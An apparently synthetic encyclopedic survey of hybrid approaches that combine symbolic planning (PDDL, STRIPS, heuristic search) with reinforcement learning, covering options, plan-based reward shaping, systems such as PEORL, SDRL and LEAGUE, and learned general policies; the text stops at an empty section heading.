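# Combining symbolic planning with machine learning

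## Logical planning models and learned policies

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action before taking it. A planning program, or planner, takes the current situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Symbolic planners do this by reasoning over a logical model, which states explicitly which actions are possible and what each one changes. An engineer has usually written that model by hand. A machine learning system instead learns its behaviour from data, by trial and error or by imitating recorded examples, so nobody has to write down how the world works.

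According to *AI Planning*, a primer by Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), planning's best-known use outside the laboratory is on the Mars Exploration Rovers. Machine learning has produced robots that use camera input to grasp and manipulate objects. Researchers are interested in combining the two because their weaknesses differ. Deep learning is often criticised for needing a lot of data, generalising poorly and being hard to interpret, as Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares (2023) note in *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making*. Symbolic planning tends to do better in these respects, but someone has to supply the model and a way to connect its symbols to cameras and motors.

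### A delivery problem in logic

In one example, a robot moves between three places, A, B and C, and carries packages one at a time. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes such a world with four predicates. A predicate is a property or relation with blanks for objects. The predicate rAt(x) means that the robot is at place x, at(x, y) that package x lies at place y, and hold(x) that the robot is holding package x. The fourth, free(), has no blanks and means that the gripper is empty. Filling the blanks with particular objects gives a fact, such as at(p, A), which means that package p lies at A.

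A state is a set of facts. If the robot is at C with an empty gripper and the only package is at A, the state is {rAt(C), at(p, A), free()}. Classical planning makes the closed-world assumption, under which any fact not in the state is false, so there is no need to record that the package is not at B or that the robot is not holding it.

An action schema (older texts say "operator") describes a kind of action, with variables in place of objects. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before the action can happen, and its effects are the facts that the action adds or deletes. Deliveries need three schemas.

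| Action schema | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick(o, l): pick up package o at place l | rAt(l), at(o, l), free() | hold(o) | at(o, l), free() |
| move(l1, l2): go from place l1 to place l2 | rAt(l1) | rAt(l2) | rAt(l1) |
| place(o, l): put package o down at place l | rAt(l), hold(o) | at(o, l), free() | hold(o) |

To apply an action, a planner removes the facts that the action deletes from the current state, then adds the facts that it makes true, and leaves all other facts unchanged. The new state is (s \ del) ∪ add, where s is the old state and del and add are the sets of deleted and added facts.

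The predicates and schemas together make up the domain model, which covers a whole family of problems. One particular problem adds the objects, an initial state and a goal. Planners commonly read both parts in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. In that notation pick looks like this, with question marks in front of variables and a type after each one, so that the robot cannot pick up a place:

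```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?o - package ?l - place)
  :precondition (and (rAt ?l) (at ?o ?l) (free))
  :effect (and (hold ?o) (not (at ?o ?l)) (not (free))))
```

A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. The goal {at(p, B)} lets the robot finish anywhere, so three states satisfy it, one for each robot position. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into a state containing the goal, with each action applicable in the state where it is executed. If the robot starts at C and p is at A, the shortest plan for taking p to B has four steps.

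| Step | Action | Preconditions it needs | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | rAt(C), at(p, A), free() |
| 1 | move(C, A) | rAt(C) | rAt(A), at(p, A), free() |
| 2 | pick(p, A) | rAt(A), at(p, A), free() | rAt(A), hold(p) |
| 3 | move(A, B) | rAt(A) | rAt(B), hold(p) |
| 4 | place(p, B) | rAt(B), hold(p) | rAt(B), at(p, B), free() |

While the robot carries p, the state contains no fact of the form at(p, …), so move can ignore the cargo. Other modelling choices are possible. *PDDL*, the language's manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), works through an example in which a briefcase carries things between home and office. Every object there has a location even inside the briefcase, so the action that moves the briefcase needs an extra clause to update the locations of its contents.

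Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A plan validator replays the actions in order, testing the preconditions at each step and the goal at the end. The standard validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first built to support the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. If a faulty planner left out the first move, VAL would find that pick(p, A) needs rAt(A) but the state contains rAt(C), so the plan fails. It can also print advice on how to repair the plan. Howey and colleagues recommend an independent checker even for planners whose designers have proved them correct, because such a proof depends on the designers' reading of PDDL, and two teams may read it differently.

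VAL checks a plan only against the model, though. If a package is too heavy for the real gripper but the model leaves out weight limits, VAL will still pass the plan.

### How planners search, and why search gets hard

A domain model and a set of objects define a graph in which the nodes are states and the arrows are actions. A plan is a path from the initial state to a goal state. With three places, one truck and one package, the graph has twelve nodes, and any search method will do. On larger graphs, planners rely on a heuristic, an estimate of the distance from a state to the goal, to choose which states to explore first.

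A planner can compute a heuristic from the schemas alone, without delivery-specific hints. One common method solves an easier version of the problem in which actions never delete anything, so a robot that has been at B still counts as being at B after it leaves. From the start state of the example, the easier problem takes four actions. If the robot moves to A, three remain (pick, move, place). If it moves to B instead, three also remain, because the robot can go to A, pick up the package and put it down at B without travelling back. The true distance from that state is four actions, so the estimate is one too low. The heuristic takes little compute, but here it gives a useless first move the same value as a good one.

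Greedy best-first search uses such estimates in the simplest way. As Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, set it out, the algorithm keeps a queue of states, initially just the start state, and repeats three steps:

1. Take from the queue the state with the lowest heuristic value, breaking ties arbitrarily.
2. Generate every state that one applicable action leads to.
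3. Stop if one of these is a goal state; otherwise add to the queue those that have not come up before.

In the example, the search expands the start state and queues "robot at A" and "robot at B", both with the value 3. If it expands "robot at B" first, it finds no new states and turns to "robot at A". The estimate then falls to 2 once the robot holds the package and to 1 once it has carried the package to B. The search reaches the goal after generating seven of the twelve states. On any problem with finitely many states, the algorithm is sound (every plan it returns is correct) and complete (it finds a plan if one exists), but it doesn't guarantee a short plan. A\* search, which ranks states by the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost, returns a lowest-cost plan as long as the heuristic never overestimates.

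The trouble is the size of the graph. Let there be k places and n packages. If the gripper is empty, each package lies at one of k places, which gives kⁿ arrangements. If the robot is carrying something, there are n choices for the package in its gripper and kⁿ⁻¹ arrangements of the rest. The robot itself can be at any of k places. The number of states is therefore

k (kⁿ + n · kⁿ⁻¹).

For three places and two packages this comes to 3 × (9 + 6) = 45 states. For ten places and ten packages it comes to 200 billion. The model hardly changes, with the same three schemas and a few more objects in the problem file. There are only 121 possible facts: ten for the robot's position, a hundred for the packages' positions, ten for what the robot holds and one for the empty gripper. Storing every state at one bit per fact would take about three terabytes. An eleventh package would add about a line to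 the problem file and multiply the number of states by more than ten.

A short PDDL description can define a huge state space, which makes the language useful and planning hard. Chen and colleagues note in their primer that solving problems in this representation is EXPSPACE-complete in general, meaning roughly that the memory required in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the description. Delivery problems are much easier than the worst case. A robot that fetches one package at a time needs at most four actions for each, so a plan of forty steps or fewer always exists for ten packages. A person sees this at once, but a search algorithm without a good heuristic may still have to examine millions of states to find such a plan. This leaves a good deal of room for learning to help.

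Because a planner can run out of time or memory on a large problem, researchers compare planners by coverage, the number of test problems each one solves within fixed limits. In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues used ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, with test problems that had up to a hundred times as many objects as the validation problems. Coverage doesn't measure how close a planner came to solving a problem or how short its plans are, and it depends on the limits the experimenters set.

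### Learning what to do

Reinforcement learning starts without the schemas. An agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the standard mathematical form, the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent has to find a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action, so as to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The value of a state s under a policy π is

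V(s) = E[r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …],

the expected discounted reward from s onwards when the agent follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a in s and follows π afterwards.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the package and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The best policy delivers on the fourth step, so the start state has the value 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving to A first also has an action value of 0.729, while moving to B first wastes a step and has an action value of 0.656. An agent with correct action values doesn't need to search, because it can take the highest-valued action in each state.

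Q-learning estimates these numbers from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of a state and an action, and after each step it corrects the entry that it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the entry. If the table starts at zero, α = 1 and the robot happens to follow the four-step route each time, the first delivery changes only the last entry, place(p, B), to 1. The second raises move(A, B) to 0.9, the third raises pick(p, A) to 0.81, and the fourth raises the opening move to 0.729, so the effect of the reward reaches one step further back with each delivery. With ten packages and a reward only for the last delivery, an agent that begins by acting at random may go a very long time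 without receiving any reward. The table would also need entries for two hundred billion states. Deep reinforcement learning handles the size by replacing the table with a neural network, which can give estimates for states the agent has never visited.

Value functions and heuristics are closely related. If the robot receives a reward of −1 per step, without discounting, the optimal value of the start state is −4, the negative of the exact distance to the goal. A planner can therefore use a learned value function as a heuristic in its search, and a planner's heuristic can provide extra reward for a learner.

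Imitation learning does not need a reward signal. A human or program expert performs the task, and a network is trained to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. Chen and colleagues, working with simulated robot arms, train on 200 successful demonstrations and minimise the squared difference between the network's movement and the demonstrator's. They attribute many of the remaining failures to covariate shift, in which the robot drifts into positions that no demonstration covered.

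A plan and a policy also differ in how they handle unexpected outcomes. Núñez-Molina and colleagues point out that a bare sequence of actions is enough only if the starting state is fixed and each action has one possible outcome. If the package slips out of the gripper on the way to B, hold(p) becomes false, so step 4 of the delivery plan no longer applies and the planner has to plan again from the new state. A policy that covers the new state can keep choosing actions without replanning. A general policy covers every problem in a domain, whatever the number of objects.

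### What each side takes as given

The deeper difference between planning and reinforcement learning is how much access the agent has to the workings of its world. In the primer, Chen and colleagues rank the possibilities from least access to most. With the least access, the agent lives once, acts, and sees what follows. Most reinforcement learning research also resets the world after each attempt so the agent can try again. With a simulator, the agent can sample the outcome of any action from any state. At the next level, the agent has the exact probabilities of every outcome. Planning gives the most access, because the agent has those exact outcomes in a structured form such as the three delivery schemas.

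An agent with only a simulator can discover by trial that picking up a package with a full gripper fails in particular states. A logical schema for the pick action covers every state and every package, including packages that do not exist yet. However, the schema must be available and correct. Reinforcement learning does not need a schema, but it needs many interactions, and a physical robot can break things or wear out during them.

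A camera produces pixels but a planner needs logical facts, so even a correct domain model needs a procedure that turns raw observations into facts. Chen and colleagues call this procedure a labelling function. For the delivery robot, it might be a rule that at(p, B) holds whenever the package is within twenty centimetres of the centre of B. It also has to cover ambiguous cases. When the robot is between C and A, for example, the rule might assign it to whichever is nearer. If the distance allowed around B is too large, a package that has fallen beside the shelf counts as delivered, and the planner will stop before the job is done. Engineers can write a labelling function by hand, train one, or use a vision-language model, which interprets images in words.

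Labelling also works on recordings. A film of one delivery may contain thousands of frames, but the set of facts changes only four times, and each change matches the effects of exactly one action. Chen and colleagues use this to turn demonstrations by a robot arm into logical plans automatically. They also drop the closed-world assumption, treating a fact missing from the state as unknown rather than false. This suits a robot with a limited field of view, because a package it cannot see may still be there.

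### Origins

The scheme of preconditions, additions and deletions comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed for robots that navigate and rearrange objects. They described the design in a technical note before the program was complete (Nilsson and Fikes, *STRIPS*, 1970) and then in a conference paper (Fikes and Nilsson, *STRIPS*, 1971). They mainly wanted to solve the frame problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as pure theorem proving and needed special axioms for everything an action left alone, so each time the robot moved, the system might have to prove again that a box was still in the same place. STRIPS listed only what an action changed and assumed that everything else stayed the same. In 1998 a committee under Drew McDermott wrote PDDL for the first International Planning Competition, so that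 researchers could run different planners on the same problems. Ghallab and colleagues intended the language to express the "physics" of a domain without any advice on how to solve problems in it. At about the same time, reinforcement learning researchers were taking up ideas that planners had long used. Sutton and colleagues introduced options, policies that run for many steps and then stop, so that an agent could choose "open the door" as a single action. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Dzeroski and colleagues (2001) described blocks through relations and had an agent learn to stack them without knowing the effects of its actions. What the agent learned on simple problems helped it with more complicated ones.

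### Where learning can enter

Learning can take over four parts of the planning process. One is the skills, the low-level controllers that carry out single actions. Nilsson and Fikes already warned against confusing an operator, which a planner applies to a model, with the routine that makes the robot move. The schema for pick doesn't describe fingers or friction, so a learned controller can handle the grasp while the planner decides what to grasp and when.

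A system can also learn a policy from small problems that a planner has solved, then use it to choose logical actions without search at run time. A more cautious approach keeps the search and learns only how to guide it, for instance with a heuristic that better distinguishes useful moves from useless ones. Mistakes in learned guidance can slow the search, but they cannot make the planner return an invalid plan, because the search still applies every action according to the schemas.

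Finally, a system can learn the model itself. A program compares records of states before and after each action and looks for what the successful cases have in common. If every recorded pick began with an empty gripper, free() becomes a candidate precondition, and if every one ended with the package in the gripper, hold(o) becomes an effect. The result depends on how varied the records are. If the robot only picked up packages at A, the program cannot tell from the data whether picking also works at B.

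Some researchers would do without the explicit model. Núñez-Molina and colleagues note that the old claim that intelligence requires symbol manipulation lost ground once deep learning succeeded in vision and language without manipulating symbols. Most reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns values or a policy without representing what its actions do. In robotics, the most ambitious version is the vision-language-action model, a large network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. A robot controlled by such a model might deliver the package to B without containing anything that corresponds to at(p, B), and its designers would not need to write schemas or a labelling function, which could contain errors.

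## The case for a planner that directs learned skills

The most cautious way to add learning to a planner changes only the bottom layer. People write the logical model, the planner uses it to order the steps, and a learning algorithm supplies the skill behind each step. Supporters argue that this division suits each part's strengths. The pick schema doesn't specify how to grasp an object, and a reinforcement learner can find a good grasp by trial and error. But the learner struggles to discover a long sequence of steps, which the planner can work out from the schemas.

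### Skills as options

The link between a logical action and a motor skill is the option, the device that Sutton and colleagues introduced for actions that last many steps. An option has three parts, usually written (I, π, β):

- I, the start condition, is the set of states in which the option may begin.
- π is the policy that chooses the low-level movements while the option runs.
- β, the stopping condition, gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

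An action schema already contains two of the three parts of an option. For pick(p, A), the preconditions define where the option may start, which is any state where the robot and the package are at A and the gripper is empty. The effects define where it should stop, which is once hold(p) is true. The learner has to find only the third part, the policy π. The labelling function tests both conditions, so the planner can run without the joint angles and the skill without the plan.

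Most systems of this kind run some version of the same loop:

1. The planner finds a plan from the current facts to the goal.
2. The agent runs the option for the next action until its effects become true or a time limit passes.
3. If the effects have become true, the skill receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts its policy.
4. The agent updates its estimate of what that action costs, or how often it fails.
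5. The planner looks for a better plan using the new estimates, or for any plan at all if a step has failed.

*SAGE* (2022), for example, puts the planned steps in a queue and treats the whole plan as failed if one of them times out. The skill receives the environment's reward plus a bonus for completing its step, so avoiding damage along the way still increases its total reward.

Some systems also learn which option to choose when the plan leaves a choice open. They treat an option that ran for k steps as one long action and correct its value once, when it ends:

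Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)].

This is the Q-learning rule with k steps of reward in place of one, and s′ is the state in which the option stopped.

### Why separate rewards speed up learning

Suppose an untrained delivery robot has a one in ten chance of completing each of its four steps by accident. If it is rewarded only for the delivery, it will receive that reward about once in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 tries. If each skill has its own reward, the robot receives the first one about once in ten tries. Once it has mastered the first skill, nearly every try reaches the starting point of the second, so it then receives the second reward about once in ten tries as well. The robot can expect to receive all four rewards within about forty tries, plus the practice it needs to make each skill reliable. In general, if a plan has n steps and the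 robot has a chance p of completing each one, the number of tries grows as n/p with separate rewards and as 1/pⁿ without them. For the forty-step plan that delivers ten packages, that means 400 tries with separate rewards and 10⁴⁰ without them.

The calculation assumes that random exploration can complete a single step. If a robot would need a million random tries to insert a peg, knowing that inserting the peg comes next helps it little.

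A planner can produce subgoals and rewards for any goal that the predicates can express, so an engineer doesn't have to specify them by hand for each one. If the owner of the delivery robot now wants the package at C, the planner returns a new sequence that uses the same skills. Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, call such an agent "taskable". They also show that the penalties and the discount factor must be chosen carefully. If every step carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting forever adds up to a penalty of only 10, so an agent that must incur a larger penalty to reach the goal will prefer to wait.

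### Plan-based reward shaping

A planner can also help without options, by adding to the reward of an agent that keeps a single ordinary policy. Added rewards can easily make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 1 each time it arrives at A, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy is then to shuttle between C and A for ever, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3, while fetching and delivering the package is worth 1 + 0.729 ≈ 1.7.

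Grzes and Kudenko, in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), avoid this with a form of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell had analysed in 1999. Whenever the agent passes from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to every state. Grzes and Kudenko run a planner on STRIPS operators and set Φ(s) to the position in the plan at which the logical version of s appears. The robot therefore earns extra reward when it moves forward along the plan and loses reward when it moves back. With Φ set to zero once the task is over, the delivery plan gives the following extra rewards.

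| Action | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward F |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(C, A) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| pick(p, A) | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| move(A, B) | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| place(p, B) | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The robot gets an encouraging signal on its very first useful move. Over the whole delivery the extra rewards, discounted to the start, come to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187 = 0. They cancel on every other route too. Along a route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

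(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This keeps the ranking of actions, and so the optimal policy, the same. In the last row of the table, delivering is worth 1 − 3 = −2, which is still more than the 0.81 − 3 = −2.19 for carrying the package back to A first.

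Grzes and Kudenko tested the method in a maze of rooms where a robot collects six flags and earns a reward at the exit proportional to the number it brings. Learners in this maze tend to settle for a few nearby flags. Plan-based shaping beat learning without shaping, and it beat a simpler potential that counted flags, because the plan also reflects which rooms connect. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) mentions a later use of the method in the strategy game StarCraft.

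The guarantee covers the agent's final policy, not how long learning takes. If the plan leads through a door that does not exist, and every state off the plan has a potential of zero, the robot is penalized each time it tries to look elsewhere. Grzes and Kudenko therefore let a state off the plan keep the potential of the last planned state that the robot visited. A bad plan still hinders learning. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko point out in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* that in some earlier experiments the agent would have done better to ignore all its prior knowledge, although only part of it was wrong. To address this, they have the agent revise the knowledge as it learns.

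### From PEORL to LEAGUE

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning* (2018) describes an early system, PLANQ, in which a STRIPS planner set the high-level behaviour and a separate Q-learner practised each high-level action. In such systems, information mostly flowed from the plan to the learner. In *PEORL*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2018), it also flows from the learner to the planner. The agent learns how much reward each action brings in each state and adds these values to the logical model. Untried actions start with very high values, so the planner tends to include them. Each new plan must have a higher total value than the last, and the process ends when the planner can find no such plan.

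Yang and colleagues tested PEORL on a taxi that fetches and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid. When the shortest route was the best, a planner without learning scored highest. They then added a bonus for deliveries that passed through one square, without including it in the planner's model. PEORL found the bonus, but the planner alone, ordinary Q-learning and a hierarchical learner with hand-made options never did. In a second test, the agent had to push a door with the right force, which the logical model did not specify, and learning reduced the number of failed pushes. Both worlds are small enough to store the learned values in a table, and Yang and colleagues did not prove that the loop converges to the best plan.

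Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, replaced the tables with deep networks whose only input was the screen image. Their main test was the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player needs more than 200 moves to fetch a key (100 points) and open a door (300 points). A standard deep Q-network often scores zero there. The researchers named six places in the room and described movement between them in logic, which produced thirteen possible subtasks. If a skill succeeded in fewer than nine of ten recent attempts, the system gave the planner a large penalty for using it, so the planner stopped using subtasks that the network could not learn. The agent learned ten of the thirteen subtasks and used seven in its final plan. It reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million samples, while a hierarchical network without a planner did not reliably do so in 2.5 million.

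SDRL relied on special code that Lyu and colleagues wrote to locate the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms in the image. It also defined subtasks by pairs of logical states, while the rival network defined them by objects. The comparison therefore shows the combined value of a well-chosen logical description and a planner, but not how much each contributed.

Illanes and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the plan, using a grid office where a robot fetches coffee and mail. Every hierarchical method they compared had the same options and carried its trained skills from one task to the next. On the last of four tasks, the version that followed a plan needed 70,000 training steps to come within about ten moves of the best route. The version that had to learn the order of the options needed at least 1.8 million to do about as well. Since both had the same skills, the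 difference comes mainly from the plan, which rules out most sequences before the agent tries them. Plain Q-learning, which carried nothing over, took 3.85 million steps.

It did find the best route, however, and the hierarchical learner without a plan eventually came within five moves of it. Illanes and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. A plan restricts what the agent may do, so the best policy that obeys the plan can be no better than the best policy that obeys only the options, which can be no better than the best policy overall. They reduced the loss by using partial-order plans, which fix only the orderings that matter. The robot must get the coffee and the mail before delivering each, but it can learn to choose which to fetch first based on its position.

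A skill that takes the whole world state as input may learn to depend on irrelevant details, such as the position of a second passenger. *RePReL* (Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues, 2021) made the next improvement by giving each skill only the facts relevant to its own action. For "pick up passenger p1", these are the positions of the taxi and p1 and whether p1 is aboard. People state these dependencies in a short logical notation, and if the statements are true, hiding the other facts provably does not make the skill worse. In the office world, RePReL reached the best policy within 15,000 steps on every task, while the sequential-plan method of Illanes and colleagues had not reached it on the simplest task after 30,000. Skills that RePReL learned with one taxi passenger also handled two and three passengers without further training. All four test worlds were grids, and the designers had to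 write the dependency statements in addition to the planning model.

*LEAGUE* (Cheng and Xu, 2022) applied both ideas to simulated robot arms with continuous movements. An operator's effects define the skill's goal, and its parameters determine what input the skill receives. A skill for picking up a peg, for example, receives only the arm's own state and the position and orientation of that peg. During training, the planner uses skills the robot has already mastered to bring the arm to the point where a new skill starts, so the robot practises a late step of a long task as soon as it has learned the earlier ones. An ordinary motion planner moves the gripper to four centimetres above the object, so the robot has to learn only the part that involves contact.

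LEAGUE beat a leading hierarchical learner by a wide margin on four long tasks, and it learned to make coffee in simulation where the strongest rivals failed. Cheng and Xu also ran the trained system on a physical arm. The logic supplied only part of the reward. A signal that arrives only when holding(peg) becomes true would have made learning slow, so Cheng and Xu used the simulator's finer rewards, which need a formula that someone has to write for each new kind of skill. For picking, the formula was 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance from gripper to peg. The reward is about 0.24 at ten centimetres and 0.90 at one.

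### Language models and other additions since 2025

In the systems described so far, people decide in advance what the options are. SORL, a 2022 system by Jin and colleagues, instead starts with a single option that acts at random until some logical fact changes. It records the facts before and after the change as a new action and pairs that action with a new skill. People supply only the predicates and the labelling function, and the system infers the action models from experience. It can produce duplicate actions, because it treats walking to the door with a key and walking there without one as different actions.

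*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to give each option a short label based on the facts before and after it. If the robot had coffee before and has delivered it after, the label is act(coffee, office). Options with the same label can share one trained policy, which goes into a library once its success rate passes a threshold. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the language model gave the same label to climbing from the right ladder to the middle one with and without the key, so the agent could use one skill for both. In the office world, the method learned faster than SORL, both when simple tasks came first and when the order was reversed.

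Illanes and colleagues had reused skills in a similar way by hand, defining one "go to the office" option for both coffee and mail. The language model automates that choice within limits set by people, since the prompt for the office world lists every place name that a label may contain. The office results come from a comparison with SORL alone.

Yao and colleagues also use the language model to turn an instruction such as "do not touch the stone" into forbidden facts, and they penalize the agent when one of them becomes true. The agent learns to obey by breaking the rule, and in the Atari game violations kept rising through the first 700,000 samples and stopped only at about 1.5 million. That may be acceptable in a game, but a physical robot would need some way to block the action beforehand.

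Other recent work uses logic to guide learning in different ways. *Learning from Less* (2025) uses a planner named Dylan, which can be trained with the same gradient methods as a neural network, only to provide reward. After an exploratory phase, Dylan picks the plan most likely to succeed and rewards the agent only for completing the planned actions in the right order. *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (2025) trains one policy to follow many instructions written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "first reach A, then B". The rule that connects symbols to raw states can change from task to task. The method outperformed the alternatives in simulated navigation and inspection tasks, including on long instructions.

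### When the model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a plan may be correct in the model but impossible to carry out. Suppose another package stands in front of p on the shelf at A. The schema for pick doesn't include obstructions, so the planner still puts pick(p, A) in the plan, and no amount of training will produce a skill that can do it. Steps can also interfere with each other. A robot may have to grip a box from above to lift it and from the side to slide it onto a low shelf, in which case how it performs step 2 determines whether step 4 is possible.

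Planning researchers say a logical model has the downward refinement property if every plan that solves a problem in the model can be carried out in detail, provided the real problem has a solution. The planner can then commit to the first plan it finds, whereas a system whose model lacks this property may have to try several plans without knowing in advance how many will fail.

Illanes and colleagues state a closely related condition for learned skills, which they call consistency. The best possible policy for each option must be certain to finish and must change exactly the facts that the schema lists. They admit this is hard to ensure, because the designer has to foresee what an optimal policy will do. Their Minecraft-like world breaks the condition. An agent that carries wood across a tool bench turns the wood into a plank, even if it needed the wood, and the schema for walking doesn't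 list this change. Following a fixed sequence still gave reasonable results there after little training, but the partial-order plans that had done so well in the office did no better than learning the order from scratch.

Even with a consistent model, unreliable skills are still a problem. If each skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a failure ends the attempt, a four-step plan succeeds 66 per cent of the time and a forty-step plan 1.5 per cent.

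The usual response is to monitor execution and replan. Illanes and colleagues work backwards from the goal to find the facts that the remaining steps need at each point in the plan. After every option, the agent looks for the shortest remainder of the plan whose required facts hold. If the delivery robot drops its package at A, it resumes at the pick. If the package falls in the right place at B, the robot skips the last step. This monitoring clearly improved the partial-order method in the Minecraft-like world, but the results were still far from good. Replanning recovers from accidents, but if the model is wrong, the planner may propose the same impossible step again. The learned costs in PEORL and SDRL address this by making the planner less likely to choose that step, but they help only if the model contains another way to the goal.

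When the existing actions aren't enough to reach the goal, the system has to learn a new one. *SPOTTER* (2020) starts a reinforcement learner when the planner can't find a plan. The learner explores until it finds a state from which the planner can reach the goal, and the system then adds an operator for getting to that state. RAPid-Learn, from the same group at Tufts University, handles changes in the world during execution. It learns a substitute for the action that has stopped working, adds what it has learned to the domain model and returns to the plan. Both systems keep the learning problem small because the planner still handles everything before and after the learned action.

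Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots that Learn to Solve Symbolic Novelties with Self-Generated RL Simulations* (2025), tried this on a physical arm in a toy kitchen. The robot had to move food from a cabinet to a pot, but its model contained no action for opening the cabinet. A vision-language model identified the objects in view, and the robot built several simulations that differed in how the door opened. It first tried turning the handle, which failed. The robot then discarded the simulations in which turning would have worked, pulled the handle instead, and went back to ordinary planning. This was a single staged demonstration, in which the researchers forced the wrong first guess and told the robot where the food was. Thierauf and Scheutz also concede that programmers must maintain a physical model as well as a logical one.

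The remaining option is to rely less on the symbolic model. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022) assumes that the model is incomplete. It uses the model only to find landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point on the way to the goal, and treats them as subgoals. The agent learns several different skills for each landmark, because the model may leave out a detail that makes some ways of reaching the landmark useless for the next step. For example, a robot that has learned to lift a box from above and from the side can discover which grip lets it finish the task. The drawback is extra training, since the agent must learn skills that it will never use. Reward shaping also treats the plan as a hint, and its guarantee holds however bad the plan is, but it does not produce separate skills that the agent could reuse for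 the next goal.

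## The case for learned policies that replace search

A planner that directs learned skills still has to search each time the goal changes. In the delivery world, that search looks wasteful, because fetching one package at a time always works. A program that learned this strategy from a few small problems would have a general policy that could deliver any number of packages without search.

Hector Geffner, Blai Bonet and Simon Ståhlberg have worked for several years on learned policies that replace search. They argue that the logical language should shape what the system learns. The domain's predicates determine the structure of the network, and small problems supply the training data. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), they also argue that a learned policy should solve nearly all of the larger test problems. If it doesn't, researchers should be able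 to explain the failure in logical terms and, where possible, repair it.

### A value function for any number of packages

A general policy can take the form of a value function, here an estimate of the number of steps left to the goal. In each state, the program computes the value of every state it can reach with one action and moves to the one with the lowest value. It keeps no queue and never backtracks. For the delivery domain, a value function that works for problems of every size can be written in four lines. Let u be the number of packages not at their destination, excluding any package in the gripper.

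| Situation | Value |
|---|---|
| Gripper empty, no undelivered package at the robot's place | 4u |
| Gripper empty, an undelivered package at the robot's place | 4u − 1 |
| Holding a package, away from its destination | 4u + 2 |
| Holding a package, at its destination | 4u + 1 |

The values along the four-step plan for one package are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. With ten packages, they start at 40 or 39 and fall in the same way.

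The function is not always exact. Suppose the robot starts at A and must take p from A to B and q from B to A. The table gives 7, but the shortest plan has 6 steps, because the robot can pick up q in the place where it has just put down p. The policy still finds that plan. It is guaranteed to reach the goal eventually as long as some action in every unfinished state lowers the value by at least 1, because the value never falls below zero.

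Ståhlberg and his co-authors built this observation into their 2022 training method. Standard reinforcement learning pushes a value function towards the equation V(s) = 1 + min V(s′), where the minimum runs over the states s′ that one action can reach. Only the exact distances satisfy this equation. The 2022 method instead penalises the network for violating the inequality V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′), and for values of V below the true distance or above twice the true distance. The change matters most in Blocksworld, where a robot arm builds towers of blocks. Finding shortest plans there is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist, but a simple strategy always works: put every block on the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. Networks trained on the inequality solved all 20 Blocksworld test problems, while those trained on the equation solved none.

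### How a relational graph network computes a value

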